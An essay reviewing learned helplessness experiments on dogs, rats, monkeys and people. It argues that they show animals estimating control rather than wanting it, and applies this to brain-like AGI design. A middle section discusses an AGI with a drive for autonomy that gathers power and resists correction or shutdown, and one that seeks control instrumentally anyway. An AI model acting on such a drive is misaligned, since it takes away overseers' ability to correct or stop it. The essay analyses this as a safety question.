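# Estimating control and wanting control: what the learned helplessness findings show, and what they imply for AGI without a drive for autonomy

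## Two meanings of control, and how to tell them apart

In psychology and neuroscience, control is the influence an agent has over what happens to it. Researchers began to study it systematically in the 1960s, first with animals that received electric shocks they could or could not stop, and later with people who faced loud noise, unsolvable puzzles or decisions about money. The best-known finding is learned helplessness, in which many animals that could not escape an earlier harm fail to escape a later one that they could. The name is still used, although the researchers who made it famous no longer think the animals learn to be passive. "Control" can also refer to a motive. People want control over their lives, and some psychologists believe that humans and other animals are born with a need for it.

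Estimating whether one has control is different from wanting it. The difference matters in a debate over whether an AI with learning and motivation like a human brain's could do without a drive for autonomy. Findings about estimating control are easy to mistake for findings about wanting it.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe a procedure in which a rat sits in a small box with electrodes on its tail. Each shock ends when the rat turns a wheel with its front paws, which it learns to do within minutes. A second rat receives the same shocks for the same length of time, but its wheel does nothing. According to the researchers, circuits in the first rat's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect that turning the wheel works. The rat wants the shock to stop, but the procedure can't show whether it also cares about being the one to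 stop it, because neither rat gets to choose between a box with a working wheel and a box where the shocks end just as soon by themselves.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, showed 50 participants pairs of shapes and, in one half of the experiment, offered £10 for picking the right shape. Participants could pick for themselves or hand the decision to a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. No rule governed which shapes won, so someone who picked alone was right half the time and could expect £5. The algorithm offered more than that on half the trials, but participants still kept the choice on about 47% of the trials where handing it over would have paid better. On average, they were indifferent between choosing and delegating when the algorithm's expected payoff was £8.15, so they were giving up £3.15 to keep choosing.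 Overconfidence explained some of this, since they put their own accuracy at about 57%, but £2.50 remained after the researchers allowed for it. Participants also judged quite accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests they knew how much money they lost by choosing for themselves.

The participants paid to choose a shape, even though the winning shape was random and their choice didn't affect their chance of winning. The rat had real control, but nobody measured whether it valued having it.

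Published work often conflates the two meanings. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue in *Born to Choose* that the need for control is innate. Their evidence includes findings that animals do worse under shocks they cannot stop and that the protective effect of control depends on the rat's prefrontal cortex. These results show that control benefits animals, but an animal can benefit from control without valuing it, just as it can benefit from a vaccination without wanting one. Leotti and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence, such as experiments in which animals and people prefer an option that leads to a further choice, and near the end of the article they acknowledge that desire for control can be distinguished from perceived control.

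Loose vocabulary makes it easier to confuse estimating control with wanting it. In *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) complain that researchers define perceived control in too many ways. Their own table of related terms lists "locus of control" and "self-efficacy", which are beliefs about how far events depend on oneself, alongside "effectance motivation", which is a drive to influence one's surroundings. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* also lists learned helplessness among motivational constructs, next to autonomy and effectance.

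### The contingency formula

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave the definition of control on which the helplessness research rests. It compares two probabilities: how likely an outcome is when the agent performs some act, and how likely the same outcome is when the agent does not. The act controls the outcome if and only if

P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the two probabilities are equal, the outcome is independent of the act. If they are equal for every act the agent could perform, the outcome is uncontrollable. Learning theorists had usually looked only at the first probability, how often a response brings a reward. Maier and Seligman's point was that an animal also needs to know how often the reward turns up anyway.

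| P(outcome given act) | P(outcome without act) | Difference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Complete, by acting |
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Complete, by refraining |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Some |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |

Suppose the outcome is a food pellet, the act is pressing a lever, and the animal has 100 opportunities to press. In the 0.5 and 0.2 case, an animal that presses every time can expect 50 pellets and one that never presses can expect 20, so pressing every time gains it 30 pellets. In the 0.5 and 0.5 case, the animal can expect 50 pellets whether or not it presses. Every situation without control lies on the 45-degree diagonal of a graph with one probability on each axis, because the two probabilities are equal. Strictly, the formula only separates situations with control from those without, but the size of the difference between the probabilities is a natural measure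 of how much control there is. Controllability, in this sense, is the degree to which an outcome depends on what the agent does.

An animal that pressed at every opportunity would collect about 50 pellets in each of the last two cases, so it could not tell from experience which one it was in. To find out, it has to sometimes not press and see whether food still arrives. Baratta and colleagues call this the foundational difference between their cognitive theory and the behaviourism before it, because an organism that ignores what happens when it does not act cannot tell causing an outcome from being present when it occurs.

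Control in this sense is also different from getting good outcomes. An animal that receives food on 90% of occasions whatever it does is well fed but has no control over the food. If food comes after 10% of presses and never otherwise, the animal has some control but gets little to eat. People sometimes confuse the two. Ly and colleagues review proposals that a high rate of reward can itself foster a feeling of control, so an experiment that changes both the success rate and the contingency cannot show which one produced the effect.

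The formula doesn't include what the agent wants, so it applies equally to an agent that wants control, one that is indifferent to it and one that would rather not have it.

### Four things to measure

A *controllability estimate* is an agent's internal judgement, right or wrong, of how controllable an outcome is. Someone who realises that the button at a pedestrian crossing is not connected to the lights has revised this estimate, perhaps without minding. An experimenter can test for such an estimate by changing the contingency and checking whether the agent's predictions or actions follow. Holding P(outcome | act) at 0.5 while raising P(outcome | no act) from 0.2 to 0.5 should lower the estimate, even though acting succeeds as often as before. The estimate may be slow or biased, but it must respond to both probabilities, because an agent that tracks only how often its acts succeed cannot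 tell whether acting makes a difference.

An agent with a *drive for control* values control in itself, even when it doesn't lead to a better outcome. We can test for this drive by offering an agent two options with equal outcomes, only one of which leaves it in control, and seeing whether it will give something up to get that option. Making everything else equal is hard. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measured control by how much the available actions differ in their likely results. They held constant both the expected value and the unpredictability of the outcomes, since people might simply enjoy variety. To rule out variety as the explanation, their second experiment compared playing for oneself with automatic play.

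A test for a drive for control has to account for people's beliefs as well as their payoffs. A person who refuses to delegate because "I am better at this" is trying to get a better result, and would count as having a drive for control only if that belief did not fully explain the refusal. This is why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how accurate they thought they were. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) puts the distinction in economic terms. The right to make a decision has instrumental value if it leads to better results, and intrinsic value if people would give up more for it than that benefit is worth.

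*Resistance to others' control* is a motive to avoid or undo another agent's power over one's choices, even if it means giving something up. To test for it, an experimenter keeps the person's outcomes the same and offers to remove someone else's power for a payment. A person can have this motive without a drive for control, or the reverse. Someone may be content to let a coin decide where to eat but furious if a colleague does. Someone else may want a say in every decision and mind the coin as much as the colleague. Replacing the other person with a random device can therefore help distinguish the two motives. If people pay to remove another person's power but not to remove the device's, that suggests resistance.

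Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that separately measures the enjoyment of free choice, the enjoyment of power over others and the dislike of interference. They found that dislike of interference best explained what participants did. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce others' interference in their earnings when it brought them nothing, although a minority gave up a meaningful part of their pay to do so. Resistance to interference can therefore be measured, but researchers still disagree about how common it is.

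*Instrumental pursuit of control* is seeking control only because it helps to reach something else. It should stop when control no longer helps. If the rat's shocks began to end on their own as quickly as they had when it turned the wheel, a rat that had turned it only for relief would have no reason to continue. It might still turn the wheel for a while, out of habit or because it hadn't yet discovered the change, so a few extra turns would be little evidence of a drive for control. As long as control is useful, an agent that seeks it instrumentally can look exactly like one with a drive for it. Outside the laboratory, control is nearly always useful, because it lets an agent correct mistakes and respond to surprises.

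The controllability estimate is the only one of the four that is not a motive. An agent can have it without any of the others, and an agent that acts to get what it wants has good reason to have it.

### Brain-like AGI and innate drives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can figure things out and get things done across the range of tasks people can handle. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (last revised 2026), divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has functions built in by the genome, including sending reward signals to the learning part.

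Byrnes defines an innate drive as a component of the reward function, the built-in rule that determines which things the agent finds rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. Hunger is an example. An explicit goal such as getting out of debt instead develops from innate drives and everything the person has learned about money.

An AGI could therefore share the brain's way of learning but have different drives. Byrnes separates the drives that general intelligence may require, with curiosity as the leading candidate, from other human drives, such as those behind guilt and loyalty, which a developer could leave out. Control and autonomy are not among the examples in either group, and much of the debate depends on which group they belong in.

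Some proposals for safer AGI leave out a drive for autonomy, meaning a drive for control together with resistance to others' control. Such a drive would give a machine a standing reason to gather power and to object when people correct it or switch it off. The helplessness research seems to raise an objection to leaving it out, because if animals without control become passive, a machine that did not care about control might be passive too. That objection holds only if the research shows that wanting control keeps animals active. If the experiments show only that animals respond to whether their actions work, a machine could do the same without wanting control.

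Leaving out a drive for control might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Byrnes argues that an experienced AGI trying to invent a better solar cell could seek out new information as though it were innately curious, because it had learned that doing so works. But Byrnes thinks a built-in curiosity drive is still necessary early in training, before the system knows enough to see the use of exploring. The same could be true of control. A machine might learn to seek control as a means to other goals without an innate drive for it, or it might need such a drive at the start to discover that its actions have effects at all.

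A person can pass the test for a drive without that drive being innate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that choosing may have become rewarding because it often goes along with good results. Someone who learned to like choosing this way would pay for it in the laboratory just as someone born liking it would.

Before anyone can use the findings on control to argue about AGI, several questions need answers:

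- When researchers gave some animals control over a shock and withheld it from others, did they measure an estimate of control, a desire for it or neither?
- Can a brain detect control, and benefit from it, without valuing it?
- When people pay to decide for themselves, how much of the payment is left after subtracting overconfidence and every practical benefit of choosing?
- Is what is left a liking for control or a dislike of other people's power, and is either of them innate?
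- Would an agent that estimated control well, but had no drive for autonomy, still explore and persist? And would it end up seeking control anyway, as a means to its other goals?

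## Experiments that give one subject control and another none

The wheel-box experiments on rats grew out of an experiment on dogs. Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a harness and gave them inescapable shocks. A day later, many of the dogs failed to escape shocks in a different apparatus, where escape was easy. When the researchers waited 48 hours before testing them, the dogs seemed normal. Either the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them could have caused the failure to escape.

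*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) separated these explanations with a yoked design, in which two subjects receive the same events but only one can influence them.

### The dogs of 1967

Seligman and Maier compared three groups of eight mongrel dogs. Each dog in the escape group hung in a cloth hammock, with its legs through holes and a panel on each side of its head. It received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart and without warning. The dog could end a shock by pressing either panel with its head. Otherwise, the shock ended after 30 seconds. All eight dogs learned to press, and they got faster during the session.

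The yoked dogs hung in the same hammock and received the same number of shocks, but their panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for the corresponding shock. In the original experiment, the researchers matched groups rather than individual dogs, though later accounts often pair each yoked dog with one partner. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

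A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a shoulder-high barrier between them. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor unless the dog had already jumped the barrier. Jumping after the shock began ended it. If the dog hadn't jumped within a minute of the lights dimming, the trial ended.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
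|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs that could end the earlier shocks did about as well as those that had received none, so shock alone did not explain the failures. The researchers retested the six worst yoked dogs a week later, and five of them failed on every trial.

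The researchers dropped two dogs from the escape group because the dogs never learned to press the panel. This may have biased the comparison by removing poor learners from only one group. But even if both dogs had failed in the shuttle box, the comparison would have been two failures out of ten against six out of eight. One of the two later took the shuttle box test and escaped normally.

In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman reported the same pattern among about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. About 100 of them did not learn to escape, the rest behaved like untreated dogs, and none fell in between. About 5% of several hundred untreated dogs also failed to learn. The researchers suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained why some shocked dogs learned to escape and some untreated dogs did not.

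The passive dogs were physically able to jump the barrier. They sometimes crossed it between trials, and when someone opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had just sat through repeated shocks would often jump across to get out. It seems the dogs still wanted to leave but did not treat jumping as a way to stop the shock.

In 1970, Maier tested whether the yoked dogs had failed to escape because they had picked up a habit of keeping still. He trained other dogs to end shocks by holding still, with panels less than a centimetre from their heads that they had to avoid touching. These dogs were slow to learn to jump in the shuttle box, but they all learned eventually. Half of the dogs that had received inescapable shocks never learned in 12 days of testing. The dogs trained to hold still had controlled the shocks without being active, so their protection came from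 control rather than activity.

### Immunization

Earlier control can also protect an animal from the effects of later inescapable shocks, which the researchers called immunization. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier first gave nine dogs ten trials in the shuttle box, where they could escape. The next day, they received 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock, and the day after that they returned to the shuttle box. They escaped about as well as nine dogs that had never received the hammock shocks. Nine others that had gone straight to the hammock did much worse.

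The researchers later added nine dogs whose first shocks in the shuttle box were inescapable. These dogs gained no protection, so familiarity with the box or with shock was not enough to protect them. But the immunized dogs had also practised the exact jump that the test required. Maier and Rhoades avoided this problem in an unpublished experiment that Maier and Seligman describe. They taught rats to end shocks by turning a wheel, gave them inescapable shocks in a tube, and then tested them in a shuttle box. Turning a wheel gives no practice at running, but the training still reduced later failures without eliminating them.

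Immunized dogs also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more often than dogs with no earlier control. The extra pressing looks a little like protest at losing control, which psychologists call reactance in people, but it could also come from expectation, since a dog that had escaped shocks the day before had reason to expect that something would work this time. Similarly, a person whose key has always opened the front door will keep turning it longer when the lock jams than someone whose key has never worked.

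### Contingency, expectation, behaviour

Maier and Seligman's 1976 theory explains helplessness as a chain:

contingency → expectation → behaviour

The contingency is whether the outcome really depends on the act, and the expectation is the animal's estimate of its control. According to the theory, behaviour follows the expectation even when it is wrong, so a person may become helpless just from being told they have no control. Both researchers have since revised this account because of brain experiments, and now think the animal learns that it has control, rather than that it lacks control.

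In the 1976 theory, an animal that expects to have no control has less incentive to act, and also finds it harder to learn later that an action works. Maier and Seligman call the loss of incentive a motivational deficit. That may sound as though the animal stops caring what happens to it, but they mean something narrower. Part of an animal's incentive to act comes from expecting that acting will bring relief. They put this in words, but a simple formula captures it:

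incentive to act = D × V − E

Here D is how much the animal expects acting to raise the probability of relief, V is how much relief is worth to it, and E is the effort. Suppose relief is worth 10 and the effort costs 1. If the animal expects acting to raise the probability of relief by 0.8, its incentive to act is 7. If it expects acting to make no difference, its incentive is −1 and it does not act, although relief is still worth 10 to it.

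Maier and Seligman summarise this by saying that the expectation "reduces the motivation to control that outcome". The outcome here is the shock, and an animal may be motivated to control a shock solely because it wants the shock to end, just as someone can be motivated to open a door without enjoying opening doors. The quotation therefore doesn't imply that animals have a drive for control that helplessness wears down.

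A drive for control would add something to the formula:

incentive to act = D × (V + K) − E

K is the extra value the animal places on being the one who brings about the relief. When D is zero, K makes no difference, and an animal with a drive for control gives up just like one without it. When D is large and the shock hurts, V alone is enough to make both animals act. They would behave differently only if relief were barely worth the effort, and relief from a painful shock is worth much more than that. The yoked experiment would therefore give much the same result whether K was zero or large.

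The remedy for helplessness is also consistent with a changed estimate of control. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) used long leashes to pull three passive dogs back and forth across the shuttle box, forcing them to make the response that ended the shock. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, and their recovery lasted. Being dragged showed the dogs that crossing ended the shock. It's hard to see how it would have made them value control more, since the experimenter was in control throughout.

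Experiments with rats support the claim that helpless animals have trouble detecting that an action works. Rats that have received inescapable shocks can still learn to run across a shuttle box once to end a shock, but they often fail if they have to cross and come back. They may fail because two crossings take more effort, or because it's harder to notice that two crossings work. Maier and Testa (1975) interrupted the shock for one second after the first crossing, which left the effort the same but made the effect of crossing easier to notice. The rats then learned as well as rats that had received no earlier shocks. When the researchers required only one crossing but delayed the end of the shock by a second, the rats with earlier inescapable shocks learned much more slowly, while the delay didn't affect the others.

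Uncontrollable rewards may have a similar effect. Pigeons that had received food regardless of what they did learned to press a pedal for food more slowly than pigeons that had earned food by pecking. Maier and Seligman caution that the results of many experiments on how far helplessness spreads could be explained in other ways. But if these pigeons were slower because they had come to expect no control, an animal can form that expectation without being harmed.

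### Noise, puzzles and an unused button

Researchers soon adapted the design for people, using loud noise or impossible puzzles instead of strong shocks. Hiroto (1974) gave one group of college students noise they could stop by pressing a button, and another group noise they couldn't stop. Later, the students could all stop the noise by sliding a hand from one side of a box to the other, but most of the second group sat and listened to it. People who had been told that success depended on chance also did worse, as did those whose questionnaire answers showed they generally attributed events to luck. Hiroto suggested that all three influences led people to expect their actions to make no difference.

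*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) reports four experiments, with 96 students in total, that tested whether the effect would carry over to a different kind of task. The first task was either a series of loud tones or a set of problems that required working out which feature of a pattern was "correct". For some students, pressing a button had no effect on the tones, or the feedback on the problems followed a fixed schedule whatever they answered. The second task was either to escape noise or to solve 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order.

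Inescapable tones made students worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams, and impossible problems made them worse at escaping noise. Impossible problems significantly impaired anagram solving only when the researchers repeated that experiment with four problems instead of three. This is the weakest of the four findings because they changed the procedure after seeing the first result. The students also knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, so the results don't show whether any helplessness extended beyond the laboratory.

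A third group in the tone experiments heard the same tones but were told only to sit and listen. These students had no control either, yet they did well afterwards. The harm seems to have come from trying to stop the noise and failing, which gives a person evidence that trying doesn't work. If lacking control were harmful in itself, the listeners should have done badly too, although they may never have thought of the noise as something to control.

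Students gave mixed accounts of their own motivation. Thornton and Jacobs (1971), whose results Maier and Seligman report, asked students why they had sat through shocks they could now escape. Sixty percent said they had no control over the shocks, so why try. Hiroto and Seligman, however, found no difference between groups in how hard students said they had tried, even though the helpless groups did worse. People may judge their own effort poorly, or much of the impairment may come from not noticing what works. Even the "why try" answers suggest only that the students would have tried if they had thought it would stop the shocks, not that they had wanted control for its own sake.

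A card-sorting task that Maier and Seligman describe measures the estimate of control more directly. Students rated their chance of success before each round, while the experimenter secretly decided whether they succeeded. Most students raised or lowered their ratings considerably after each result. Students who had earlier heard inescapable noise barely changed theirs, as if they thought the result had little to do with their skill. In a guessing game, where skill shouldn't matter, the groups did not differ. The ratings reflect the students' estimate of their control, not whether they like having it.

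Glass and Singer (1972), whose research Maier and Seligman also report, found that believing they had control helped students even when they didn't use it. The students worked while listening to a loud recording that mixed Spanish and Armenian speech with the sounds of a typewriter and other office machines. Those who could turn the noise off with a button persisted longer at problems, proofread better and found the noise less irritating than yoked students. Another group had a button that they believed would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to press it. None of them did, and they performed as well as the students with real control.

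The students with the unused button heard as much noise as the others, so the benefit must have come from what they believed. They may have enjoyed feeling in control, but they could also expect that the noise would never become worse than they were willing to bear. A passenger may find turbulence easier to sit through after hearing that the pilot can land at any time, without wanting to fly the plane. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could give one group the button and promise another that the noise would stop automatically as soon as it became too much.

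### Perceived control in two recent experiments

Recent experiments measure perceived control more closely than the early ones did. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave healthy young adults electric shocks to the hand together with bursts of noise. After about eight seconds, a shape appeared on a screen, and participants had to press the arrow key that went with it. For the 50 people with control, the right key ended the shocks and noise, while a wrong or late answer brought another four seconds. For 80 others, the keys did nothing, and the length of each trial matched the average for a set of participants with control. Another 38 did the task without shocks or noise. The researchers had told all 130 people who received shocks that correct key presses would stop them.

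People with control felt less helpless than the yoked participants, but the groups did not differ significantly in depressed mood or anxiety. Women with control also had a smaller increase in negative feelings than yoked women, but control made no such difference for men. The controllable condition was fairly harsh, since people had to endure several seconds of shock on every trial before they could do anything. They rated their control at only 3.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 and 2.2 in the two yoked groups.

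The researchers then grouped the 130 people who had received shocks by how their ratings of control changed over the experiment. They found three patterns:

- 50 people felt little control throughout.
- 28 people felt more control as the task went on.
- 52 people felt a steady, medium amount of control.

Of the 80 people without control, 38 were in the rising or medium groups, so nearly half felt they had some control when they had none. After allowing for actual control, the group people belonged to accounted for about 22% of the variation in helplessness and 9% of the variation in how much depressed mood increased, but had no detectable effect on anxiety. The rising group, most of whom had control, did no better than the medium group, most of whom did not.

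The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the results don't establish that believing in control protects people. People who were already becoming miserable may have rated their control lower. The low group also received about a quarter of a second more shock and noise per trial than the medium group, and the eight people in it who did have control rarely found the right key. The researchers had tried to change beliefs by telling half of the people without control that they coped better than 91% of others and asking them to recall past successes. This did not raise their confidence in coping or improve any of the outcomes.

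Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, raised perceived control. Most of their 768 online participants played a game in which they tried to stop a spinning wheel on a target. Making the wheel faster or the target smaller made people feel less in control. People who felt less in control also felt more stressed, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult they found the game and how often they won. Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.13 points less stress in the first study, which had 473 people, and 0.33 points less in the second.

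The second study also tested whether a feeling of control would protect people from later stress. First, 201 people played an easy version of the wheel game and 94 watched relaxing videos. Some then prepared for a stressful social test they expected to take, while others prepared for a milder task. Stress rose by 12.8 points among the players and by 20.6 points among the video watchers. When the researchers revealed that nobody would have to take the test, stress fell by 20.0 points among the players and by 13.9 among the video watchers.

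| Change in stress rating | After the wheel game | After the videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the stressor began | +12.8 | +20.6 | 7.8 |
| After learning it would not happen | −20.0 | −13.9 | 6.1 |

This is good evidence that playing the game reduced later stress, but weaker evidence that control was the reason. The viewers were not yoked to the players. The players had also succeeded repeatedly, won money and stayed active, any of which might have helped. In analysing stress during the game, the researchers allowed for how often people won. The same adjustment can't show whether control reduced later stress, because the people watching videos had nothing to win. A better comparison would give a second group the same wins at the same moments, regardless of when they pressed the key.

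Fielder and colleagues introduce their research with the idea that humans have a fundamental need to be effective. Their results fit this idea, but they would be the same if feeling in control only made people expect to cope with whatever came next.

### The monkeys that lost their lever

An older experiment is harder to explain without a drive for control. According to Maier and Seligman, Stroebel (1969) trained rhesus monkeys to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and also let them control loud noise, annoying light and mild shocks. Stroebel then retracted the lever so that the monkeys could see it but not press it. There was no heat, noise, light or shock after that.

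The monkeys deteriorated anyway. At first they responded frantically. Their brain temperature became irregular and their daily rhythms broke down. Later they grew weak and listless, their fur became matted, and they performed unpredictably on other lever problems. Some pulled out their hair, and two spent hours trying to catch insects that weren't there.

In most yoked experiments, the animal without control still receives shocks, and the shocks may cause its distress. Stroebel's monkeys lost only the lever. If an animal deteriorates after losing control even though nothing bad follows, perhaps control mattered to it for its own sake.

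But the monkeys didn't know that nothing bad would follow. They had learned that the chamber could overheat or deliver a shock, and that the lever protected them. When they could no longer reach it, they had good reason to expect danger they couldn't stop. Similarly, someone who loses an inhaler may panic long before an asthma attack because they fear being unable to treat one, not because they enjoy using the inhaler.

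A learned expectation of danger should fade over quiet days, though, and the monkeys went from frantic activity to lethargy instead of returning to normal. This is some evidence for a drive for control, but it isn't decisive. Fear can long outlast danger, and broken sleep and disturbed body rhythms can keep an animal unwell after the original cause has gone. The monkeys may also have missed having something to do, since a lever gives a caged animal an occupation as well as control.

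Maier and Seligman discuss the monkeys alongside other cases of "experimental neurosis", in which they say nobody had deliberately varied controllability. The experiment lacked a comparison with monkeys that had first learned a reliable signal that the heat, noise and shocks were over for good. If those monkeys still deteriorated when the lever was withdrawn, fear of what was coming would explain it poorly, and a drive for control would become more plausible. If they stayed well, the lever had probably mattered only as protection. Expected danger explains most of what happened without an extra motive, but the experiment doesn't rule out a drive for control.

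### Assigned control and chosen control

Another experiment on monkeys shows why researchers usually assign control at random. Brady and colleagues (1958) gave four "executive" monkeys a lever that prevented shocks, and yoked four others to them. The executives developed stomach ulcers and died, while the yoked monkeys did not. Control may not have been the cause, because the researchers had started all eight monkeys on the lever and chosen the four that began pressing first as the executives. Maier and Seligman point out that these may have been the most emotional animals, and so perhaps the most likely to get ulcers anyway. When Jay Weiss later assigned rats at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers than the yoked ones.

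Random assignment lets researchers measure what control does for an animal, because the animal's own character no longer affects whether it has control. But the animal also can't choose whether to have control, so all these experiments, like those with the rats' wheel boxes, measure benefit from control and not desire for it. A yoked animal usually never experiences a lever that works, so it has no basis for preferring one.

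Control protects rats from some effects of shock but not others. Baratta and colleagues note that shocks raise a rat's stress hormones just as much when it can end them as when it can't, and that both kinds of shock reduce its liking for sugar water and its daily running. Measuring these benefits more carefully would not show whether rats want control, because a rat might seek control for the protection it does bring, or might not care about control, and perform the same in a shuttle box later.

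## Brain manipulations in rats: detecting control without wanting it

Disconnecting a rat's wheel removes both the rat's control over the shock and its brain's detection of that control. Drugs that act on one part of the brain can change the detection without changing the control. Steven Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder has used them to stop rats from detecting control that they have, and to imitate the brain's response to control in rats that have none. These results are the main reason Maier and Seligman revised their theory.

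### Passivity as the default

The 1976 theory left two facts unexplained. In rats, helplessness usually fades within two or three days, although a learned expectation ought to last longer. Inescapable shock also disturbs rats' sleep, makes them less aggressive and less sociable, and strengthens their learning of new fears. It isn't obvious why expecting to have no control would have all these effects.

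According to Baratta and colleagues, a brainstem region called the dorsal raphe nucleus accounts for both facts. Roughly a third of its 30,000 or so neurons in the rat release serotonin, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another. Serotonin from the raphe increases fear when it acts in the amygdala and inhibits escape when it acts in the periaqueductal gray, part of the midbrain. *Controllable stress facilitates increased effort in social and nonsocial tasks* (Costanza-Chavez, 2025) reports that inescapable shock raises serotonin in the raphe to between two and five times its normal level. The serotonin neurons then overreact for a few days, because receptors that normally restrain them have become less sensitive. Even five minutes with a young rat makes them release a large amount of serotonin. The receptors recover at about the time helplessness fades.

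Destroying the raphe prevents helplessness, and so does a drug that quiets its serotonin neurons, whether the rat receives it during the shocks or at the later test. A drug that excites the same neurons makes rats behave as though they had been through inescapable shock, even if they have never been shocked. The unshocked rats had no chance to learn that their actions were useless, so a rat can become passive without learning that.

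The raphe also responds to shocks that a rat can end. Serotonin at first rises much as it does in a yoked rat, but about 40 minutes into a 100-minute session it has fallen almost to normal. The regions that excite the raphe respond equally whether or not the rat can end the shock, so something else must inhibit the raphe in rats with control. Baratta and colleagues argue that the raphe is unlikely to detect control by itself, because it is small and lacks the information about touch and movement it would need. Almost all of its direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, and that input excites neurons within the raphe that inhibit the serotonin neurons. In a press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), Maier described control as "detected by the cortex, which then sends inhibitory signals to the brainstem".

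The proposed circuit has two branches:

- prolonged shock → more activity in the raphe → passivity and fear
- control over the shock → prefrontal cortex → less activity in the raphe

Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". Animals become passive under prolonged harm without learning to, but they have to learn that they have control. A comparison of two shock procedures, neither of which gives rats any control, fits this account. According to Conoscenti and Fanselow (2019), in *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype*, 100 inescapable shocks of eight seconds each impair later escape, whereas 15 much shorter shocks do not. But 15 shocks may also be too few for a rat to learn that nothing works, so the drug experiments are better evidence.

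The new theory reverses the earlier account of what the animal learns, but it still describes an estimate of control rather than a desire for control.

### Silencing and exciting the prefrontal cortex

In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (2005), Amat, Baratta and colleagues tested the circuit by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into rats' medial prefrontal cortex before the shock session. Rats with a working wheel learned to turn it as quickly as usual. But their raphe responded as strongly as that of yoked rats, and they later froze more and failed to escape in a shuttle box. The drug had no effect on yoked rats or on rats that received no shocks, so it removed the benefit of control rather than causing passivity by itself.

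A rat in this condition still wants the shock to stop and still does what stops it. But it seems either not to register that its own action worked or to be unable to use that information.

The experiment doesn't exclude the possibility that the drug instead removed a drive for control. Activity in the prefrontal cortex may make being in control satisfying, and that satisfaction may protect the rat. But the rats turned the wheel just as well with this region silenced, so wanting relief was enough to keep them turning it, without a drive for control that depends on the region.

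Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008), in *Activation of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex During an Uncontrollable Stressor*, instead excited the prefrontal cortex with a drug while rats received shocks they could not end. The raphe responded less than usual, and the rats later escaped normally. They also coped better with another session of inescapable shock. Exciting the region without shock gave no lasting protection.

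In rats, control and protection can therefore each occur without the other. The drug may have made the rats that were protected without having control believe they had it, or it may have inhibited the raphe without changing any estimate of control. Researchers could check by testing whether rats with an excited prefrontal cortex try harder to end the shocks, as an animal that expected control should. Neither explanation requires the rats to want control.

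In *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (2006), Amat, Paul and colleagues examined how the protection lasts. Rats received shocks they could end, then 100 inescapable shocks a week later, and took a shuttle box test the next day. Earlier control reduced the serotonin response to the inescapable shocks to the level that escapable shocks normally cause. Silencing the prefrontal cortex during the first session removed this benefit.

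Silencing the region during the second session also left the rats unprotected in the shuttle box. A drug that stops neurons from making the new proteins they need to store lasting memories had the same effect when rats received it in the first session, but not in the second. The researchers concluded that the prefrontal cortex processes information about control and uses it later, and that it may also store the information in between.

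This protection extends to quite different kinds of harm. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that had control over shocks and lost a fight with another rat a week later. These rats showed none of the usual effects of defeat, even though different experimenters ran the two sessions on different floors of the building. Rats that had control at 35 days old still benefited 56 days later.

After a rat has experienced control, the neurons that connect its prefrontal cortex to the raphe also become active during inescapable shock. If their activity reflects an estimate of control, the estimate is wrong then. Similarly, someone who has always managed to repair their own car may stay calm for a while when the engine can't be fixed.

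### Goal-directed actions and habits

The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex may have turned the wheel out of habit. Psychologists distinguish two systems for learning actions. The goal-directed system tracks how much the outcome depends on the action and how much the animal values the outcome. The habit system links the action to a situation. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar. If its pressing is goal-directed, it will press less when sugar starts to arrive whether or not it presses, or when it is full. If pressing has become a habit, seeing the lever is enough to keep it pressing. People likewise sometimes set off for the office out of habit on a day off.

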